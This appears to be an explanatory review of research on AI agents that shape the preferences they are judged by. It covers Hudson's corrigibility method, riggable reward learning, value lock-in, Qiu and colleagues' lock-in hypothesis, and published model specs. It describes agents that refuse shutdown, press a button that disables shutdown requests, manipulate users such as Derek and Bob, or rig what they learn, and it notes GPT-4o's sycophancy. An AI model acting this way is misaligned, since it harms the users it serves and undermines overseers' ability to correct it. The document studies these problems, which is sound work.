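| Person at the start | Agent that keeps the first record | Agent with a new record at every step |
|---|---|---|
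| Natural Bob | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Influenced Bob | Keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories | Keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories |
| Derek, who wants to be a poet | Pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing | Pushes him into poetry, then stops once he hates it |
| Normal news reader | Always shows clickbait | Shows clickbait, then switches to news once the reader is disillusioned |

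Refreshing the record of Derek's preferences limits the damage. If the developer refreshed it every ten steps, Derek would spend up to about ten steps hating his work, at 10 points a step, before the agent let him stop. But if giving up poetry revived his old ambition, the next refresh would record that ambition and the cycle would start again.

Frequent refreshing can also make an agent more intrusive. Charlie's agent frightened him into aiming for 3 units of water a day so that he would drink the 2 he wanted. A new record would now show that he wants 3 units and drinks only 2. According to Carroll and colleagues' list of best policies, an agent scored by this version of Charlie should frighten him into aiming for 4. With the first record, the agent would have stopped at 3. (The paper states that replanning leaves this example unchanged, which is hard to square with that list.)

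### Accepting a refresh without seeking one

The TI-ignoring agent accepts new records because it plans on a false assumption about its own future. Rewarding an agent for accepting them is more direct, but can also go wrong. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. By default, the agent goes straight to its goal and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusals, it detours to press the button first. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it loops back to trigger more requests. An assistant rewarded for accepting new records might likewise keep unsettling Alice so that she always has new preferences to report.

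Hudson wants goals to be corrigible, meaning that they give an agent no reason to avoid updates that arrive through an approved channel. The method first lets the agent refuse any update at no cost. It then scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

$$R_C(s, a) = Q(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\text{accepts}]$$

The first term is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action and refused the update. Suppose this term is 10 for going straight and 9 for the detour to the button, and the bonus is 0.1. Going straight and accepting the update then scores 10.1, going straight and refusing it scores 10, and the detour scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore goes straight and accepts the update.

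Hudson proves that, until an update arrives, the new goal performs as well as the original. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival, that the results of the agent's actions don't depend on its goal, and that blocking updates has at least a small downside for the agent.

One test used a grid in which agents earned rewards for picking fruit, whether ripe or unripe. If an agent picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. Agents were meant to pick fruit as they would if no updates existed, and to accept any update they received. Agents trained with Hudson's method came closest. Agents given a large reward for updates did almost as well overall, but they often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to go after supervised fruit. In a second grid, based on the shutdown example, Hudson's method usually produced the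 intended behaviour, while the alternatives almost never did.

Because the score is calculated as if the agent refuses the update, the agent should also gain nothing from influencing the next record. It could still gain from changing Alice for other reasons, such as to affect what she cooks. Hudson warns that an agent may prevent updates as a side effect, and that serious harm could occur before anyone requests one. The method also doesn't distinguish good updates from bad ones, so an agent built this way would accept a record of influenced Bob's preferences as readily as one of natural Bob's. Hudson notes that Carroll and colleagues ask which moment's preferences to use, while this work is about allowing updates at all.

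### What the person would have wanted anyway

Another approach is to let the preferences used to judge the agent change over time, but only in ways the agent can't affect. The natural shifts objective does this by judging each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the agent. The agent can't alter this baseline, so it can't raise its score by influencing the record. But the developer has to know how Alice's preferences would have changed over the years without her assistant, which nobody can observe.

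The recommender study by Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to represent having no recommender. The simulated users' tastes then drifted in the opposite direction from the one they took under the trained recommenders. The researchers also accept that any list of safe changes will probably be incomplete, so a penalty for departing from the list will sometimes penalize a safe recommender.

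Even a perfect prediction may not help. Derek would have remained ambitious without the agent, so under this objective the agent still pushes him into poetry. Likewise, the news reader would have kept their trust if they had seen only ordinary news, so the agent keeps scoring clickbait at 3 and news at 2 long after the actual reader has become disillusioned.

The starting point of the prediction matters too. Suppose Bob is already influenced when the developer begins. Left alone, he would recover after one step, so the agent exposes him once, as he wishes, and then stops. If the developer instead restarts the prediction at every step from Bob's current state, the agent exposes him each time, because his predicted recovery is always one step away, and he never recovers. The developer therefore needs to keep the original starting point, even though the prediction has to cover a longer period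 every year.

A stricter version requires the agent to keep the person's preferences on their natural course and, within that limit, to maximise real-time reward. Such an agent would leave Derek alone. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best policy that meets the requirement is to do nothing.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

The agent could also learn what the person wants as it goes along, provided it can't steer what it learns. The record then wouldn't have to come from a prediction about life without the agent. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is worth 10 points if the goal is to be a banker and 1 point if it is to be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child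 can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. In an unriggable process, the expected result of the learning is the same whatever the agent does:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and $e(h)$ is the average of the reward functions it might have learned by the end of that history.

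An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game and give it the goal of making that side win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

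The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means the goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. For example, if the child's parents always agree, it doesn't matter which of them the child asks.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid where an agent lost 0.1 points per step and the father stood closer than the mother. They compared an ordinary learner, which adopts the first answer it hears, with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say if asked. They scored both as if the mother's answer were correct.

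| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Goes to hear the mother's answer, though it knows what she will say | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and pursues banking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying for refreshes. The learner knew both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, it could still count half the reward for banking. An assistant that expected Alice to give up her diet might put off the next refresh for a similar reason.

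Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They imagine telling an agent to pursue a goal written in an envelope:

- If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the agent can't influence it.
- If the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own.
- If the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can't influence it, whatever it writes.

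In Alice's case, the first instruction is like recording her preferences before she used the assistant, the second is like an ordinary refresh, and the third is like asking what she would have wanted without the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Refreshes are such modifications, so a developer who wants to rule out rigging has to decide much more before the agent starts running.

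Everitt and colleagues compare two ways of building an uninfluenceable learner. The first treats everything the user says as evidence about a fixed underlying preference. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, this agent goes to the user as soon as it can to find out what to gather, and ignores sources it knows to be unreliable. But the designer has to specify how likely the user is to say each thing given what they really want, including when the agent has misled them. The agent can't learn these probabilities from data because it never observes the underlying preference. If the designer gets them wrong, the agent may dismiss a sincere change of mind. The method also assumes that the user has one fixed preference, which may not be true of someone who changes over the years.

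The second learner estimates what the user's instructions would have been if the agent had followed a safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent infers that its target would have rewarded diamonds under that policy, so it gathers them. It has to learn what causes Alice to give new instructions, and those causes must work the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. It doesn't need a theory of how her words reflect her real wishes.

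This agent may ignore a real change in a person's preferences if the change wouldn't have happened under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant notices a symptom, Alice sees a doctor, and she decides to give up salt. If she would never have learned of the health problem under the safe policy, the agent's target would still favour salty food.

Neither learner would protect Derek. His ambition is a fact about him that the agent can discover without rigging anything, and acting on it makes him miserable.

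Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would learn in one of these two ways but plan as if its learning process will never change, so it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing that process. If the agent began to dismiss what Alice told it, she could switch it to a process that follows her latest instructions. But by then the agent might have had years to influence those instructions.

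## Could fixed targets freeze the values of a whole society?

An assistant that holds Alice to her diet affects one person. Some philosophers and AI researchers also worry about value lock-in, in which AI fixes the values of a whole society and later generations can't change them.

### What value lock-in requires

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses the term "value lock-in" for an event that makes one value system or set of value systems persist for an extremely long time. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts a dystopia that humanity can never escape as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because either would destroy humanity's long-term potential.

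*What is lock-in* collects several definitions of the term. One covers any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. A narrower one, from the physicist Jess Riedel, uses the idea of a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. By his definition, the agency's values are locked in if they never change and the agency is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

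*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to freeze a society's values. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget the rules and reinterpret them. A digital institution could store exact copies of its values, correct any errors in the copies and run AI systems that keep applying those values. If it were dominant and nothing from outside disrupted it, it could pursue the same values for millions of years or more.

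Nobody has observed such an institution, so all of this is argument. An earlier version of the case held that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. *Weak point in “most important century”* concedes that the original discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report.

A fixed target can cause value lock-in only if three conditions hold at the same time. The table compares a personal assistant with a single model that serves a large part of society.

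| Condition | Assistant with one person's fixed record | Widely used model with one fixed set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revise the target | Not usually met, since the developer can record the person's preferences again | Met only if the developer can't or won't retrain or replace the model |
| Something enforces or preserves it | Sometimes met for that one person, as with Alice's dinners | Met if the model keeps its users from changing their values, or resists correction |
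| It reaches across society | Not met, since each user has a different record | Met if most people rely on the same model |

A million assistants that each preserved their own user's starting values would preserve a million different sets of values. Society would also keep changing as people died and young people took their place. If young people replaced 1.5% of adults each year, half of all adults would be newcomers after about 46 years, even if no adult's values ever changed. Most change in public opinion seems to come from this replacement, so the assistants would block the smaller source of change, which is adults changing their minds. They would do more damage if they also taught children to think like their parents.

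The bigger risk comes from what the assistants have in common. A developer usually trains one model for everyone, so any slant in the model's answers about politics or family life reaches all of its users. At present, these models don't stay in use for long. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026 and, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), plans to retire it from ordinary chats on 23 December. But its replacement can have the same values if the developer trains both models to follow the same rules.

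### Can a model that keeps learning also cause lock-in?

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that regularly retraining a model on what people currently think, which a developer might do to avoid lock-in, can also cause it. The model learns people's beliefs and repeats them back, people become more confident, and the next version learns from those more confident people. Qiu, He and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade, which is a much weaker condition than lasting for millions of years.

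In the mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them measures it with some random error. The AI gives weight $\lambda_1$ to each user's stated belief, and each user gives weight $\lambda_2$ to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The users treat the AI as an independent source, though its belief partly consists of theirs, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

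When confidence travels from the AI to the users and back, it is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2$$

If this product is above 1, the echoed confidence grows exponentially, while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. The earliest measurements, including their errors, eventually outweigh all later ones. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never settles on the true number. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches it.

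With 100 users and weights of 0.2, for example, the product is 4, so five round trips multiply the echoed confidence by 1,024. With weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echoed confidence shrinks toward zero.

Qiu and colleagues call their condition relatively weak, because with 100 users both weights need only exceed 0.1. They add that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. If the AI gives all its users a combined weight of $k$, each user's weight is $k/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $k\lambda_2 > 1$, whatever the number of users. An AI that gave its users a combined weight of 1 would cause lock-in only if they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

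The same would be true of an assistant retrained on one person. With a single user, the condition is $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, so either the person or the AI must trust the other's belief more than their own. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalising models only shrinks the echo chamber to one person rather than removing it.

A frozen target has the opposite effect in this model. If the AI stops learning from its users, $\lambda_1$ is 0, so the product is also 0. The AI's frozen belief may be wrong, but its confidence stays the same while the users keep collecting evidence, so their evidence eventually outweighs the AI's belief.

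This protection depends on people having evidence that the AI doesn't control, and an assistant that chose what they read could take away much of that evidence. It also depends on a true number existing to measure. Nobody can repeatedly measure how much freedom matters compared with security, so the proof applies more to false beliefs than to values.

### Simulated people and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with written opinions, using a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model played an expert that read all 100 opinions and announced a combined view. The simulated people then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust the expert. The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people.

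In all four, the group's opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started split, with an average near 0.5, and clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

These simulated people had no source of new facts and followed instructions to trust the expert. The experiment shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but not that real people would behave this way. Some of the simulated people also moved to more hedged views. How often they did so depended on the language model used, so some of the results may be specific to particular models.

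Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad concepts at the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. Most of their tests used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity can be written as

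$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\mathcal{T}| \,/\, |\mathcal{T}_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the size of the whole tree, and $|\mathcal{T}_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest branch containing both $u$ and $v$, two concepts picked at random from the conversations. If the tree had 10,000 concepts and the smallest branch containing each pair had 100, $D$ would be 0.5. $D$ is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all the same.

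The table gives the results on this measure for the value-related concepts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over time among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time among GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend when the website switched to a new version | Downward for all three versions tested |
| Effect of new versions on the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between them | Downward, but not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

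The researchers repeated the last test with other measures and sets of conversations. All six results pointed downward, and two were statistically significant.

The changes at version switches are the best evidence here for the loop, because most other influences on what people talk about change gradually. But the researchers say they aren't certain what caused the drops. If a new version is better at certain jobs, people might bring it a narrower range of questions. Someone would need to compare versions trained on new human data with versions that improved in other ways to separate this effect from feedback. Qiu and colleagues would like AI companies to run randomised experiments on their own chatbots.

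The measure also tracks which concepts people write about, not what they believe. Two users who argue for opposite immigration policies bring up the same concepts. So measured diversity could fall while people disagreed as much as ever, or stay high while they all came to agree.

### Training models to follow moral change

One response to the fear of lock-in is to teach models how values change. *ProgressGym* (2024), which calls this "progress alignment", argues that models trained on today's values could reinforce today's moral blind spots, much as a model trained in an earlier century might have defended practices that most people now reject.

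The project used nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent different periods. It set three tasks:

- keeping up with values as they change
- predicting moral progress before it happens
- managing the loop in which people and AI change each other's values

It also provided two kinds of starting method. Lifelong methods keep updating the model as new evidence about people's values arrives, and extrapolative methods try to predict how those values will change.

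If support for a policy rose from 40% to 50% over a century, the simplest extrapolation puts it at 60% a century later, whether the policy is abolishing slavery or persecuting a minority. Historical text can show which way values moved, but someone still has to judge whether the movement was progress. The surviving text also comes mostly from people who could write and whose work others chose to keep.

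A year later, Qiu and colleagues studied the feedback loop that the third task covers. Their results are a reason not to rely on lifelong updating alone, because a model that tracks people's changing values may be tracking changes it caused. The same thing happened when a developer updated the record of Bob's preferences after he had been influenced.

### Who can rewrite the rules for current models?

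Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, but with little independent guidance on how to write them. These documents are the closest thing to a shared target for a widely used model.

OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) dates the first version to May 2024 and updates to February and April 2025. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a later version, from October. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe another update in August 2026, and the company published a major revision on 29 October. OpenAI has therefore published at least six versions in two and a half years.

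OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company changes the Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final text. OpenAI also collects public feedback and says it has made many changes as a result, but outsiders have no vote. Users and developers can override many of the defaults for their own purposes, but not the hard rules.

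OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 revision, which reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under a new section, models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. If models behave this way, OpenAI can keep revising their values. But the company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

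The revision also covers users who may change their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out that risk and help the person think it over. It should not treat its prediction of what the person will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

The same approach would let Alice's assistant remind her of her health problems and then order the fast food if she still wanted it. An agent scored by her initial preferences would refuse to order it. The passage also warns against models that privately decide what a future society should choose, which is a risk with any method that extrapolates moral progress.

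According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised spec explains how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance as using a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. Alice's old preference is therefore evidence about what she wants now, not the standard for scoring the assistant's actions.

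Anthropic has rewritten its document, called a constitution, more drastically. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* describes the first version, from 2023, as a set of rules-based guidelines. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the January 2026 version relies more on principles but keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Anthropic uses the document directly in training, including to rank the model's responses.

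*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. People at Anthropic led the writing, but models trained under earlier guidance contributed to the text that shapes later models. This is a small version of the loop that worries Qiu and colleagues, and nobody has measured whether it has any effect. According to the document, it is likely to change again. It also treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, which doesn't automatically give priority to either their first wishes or their latest ones.

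An article in Lawfare asks whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to amend it.

### Permanent values and drifting ones

In 1972, many Americans supported laws against interracial marriage. If developers had permanently fixed a model's values to match public opinion that year, the model would still treat this as a common, respectable view. Today's developers presumably have blind spots too, and fixing a model's values now could preserve them.

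The frequent revisions over two and a half years show that developers aren't currently fixing their models' values permanently. But the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* is about future systems powerful enough to keep anyone from changing them, and the revisions so far don't show whether such systems would allow more.

The opposite fear is that values will drift without a fixed point. At least one model has clearly drifted from its developer's rules. *SpecEval* reports that an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the written Model Spec still prohibited this.

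Written values can drift too. Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's October 2026 text with the previous version and found that most of the structure, including the red-line principles, was the same. But OpenAI had dropped "love humanity" and "be curious" as separate sections, and it described such cuts as removing style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. One edit like this may do little harm, but a long series could produce values the original writers would have rejected, even if each step seemed reasonable to the people who approved it. This is a theoretical concern that no one has observed over a long series of versions.

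Someone could also change the values deliberately. A model that accepts every authorised correction will accept them from whoever controls the company, including people who want to use it to influence public opinion. Hudson's method for making agents accept updates likewise didn't separate good updates from bad ones. A value that nobody could change would protect against this, but it would also be permanent if it turned out to be wrong.

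Publishing the rules offers some protection against both drift and capture. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. Old versions don't bind the model, but they stay available as a fixed point for comparison, so anyone can see what the company removed, as Mowshowitz did. The protection depends on someone comparing the versions, especially since OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about every update. It also covers only the written rules, so it wouldn't have prevented the GPT-4o update.

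Both companies combine a few firm prohibitions with a larger body of guidance they expect to revise. This seems sensible, because fixing some values would do more harm than fixing others. Few people would feel trapped by a ban on helping to make bioweapons, even if it lasted for centuries. A model that taught everyone one company's idea of a good family for that long would be much closer to what Ord and MacAskill fear.
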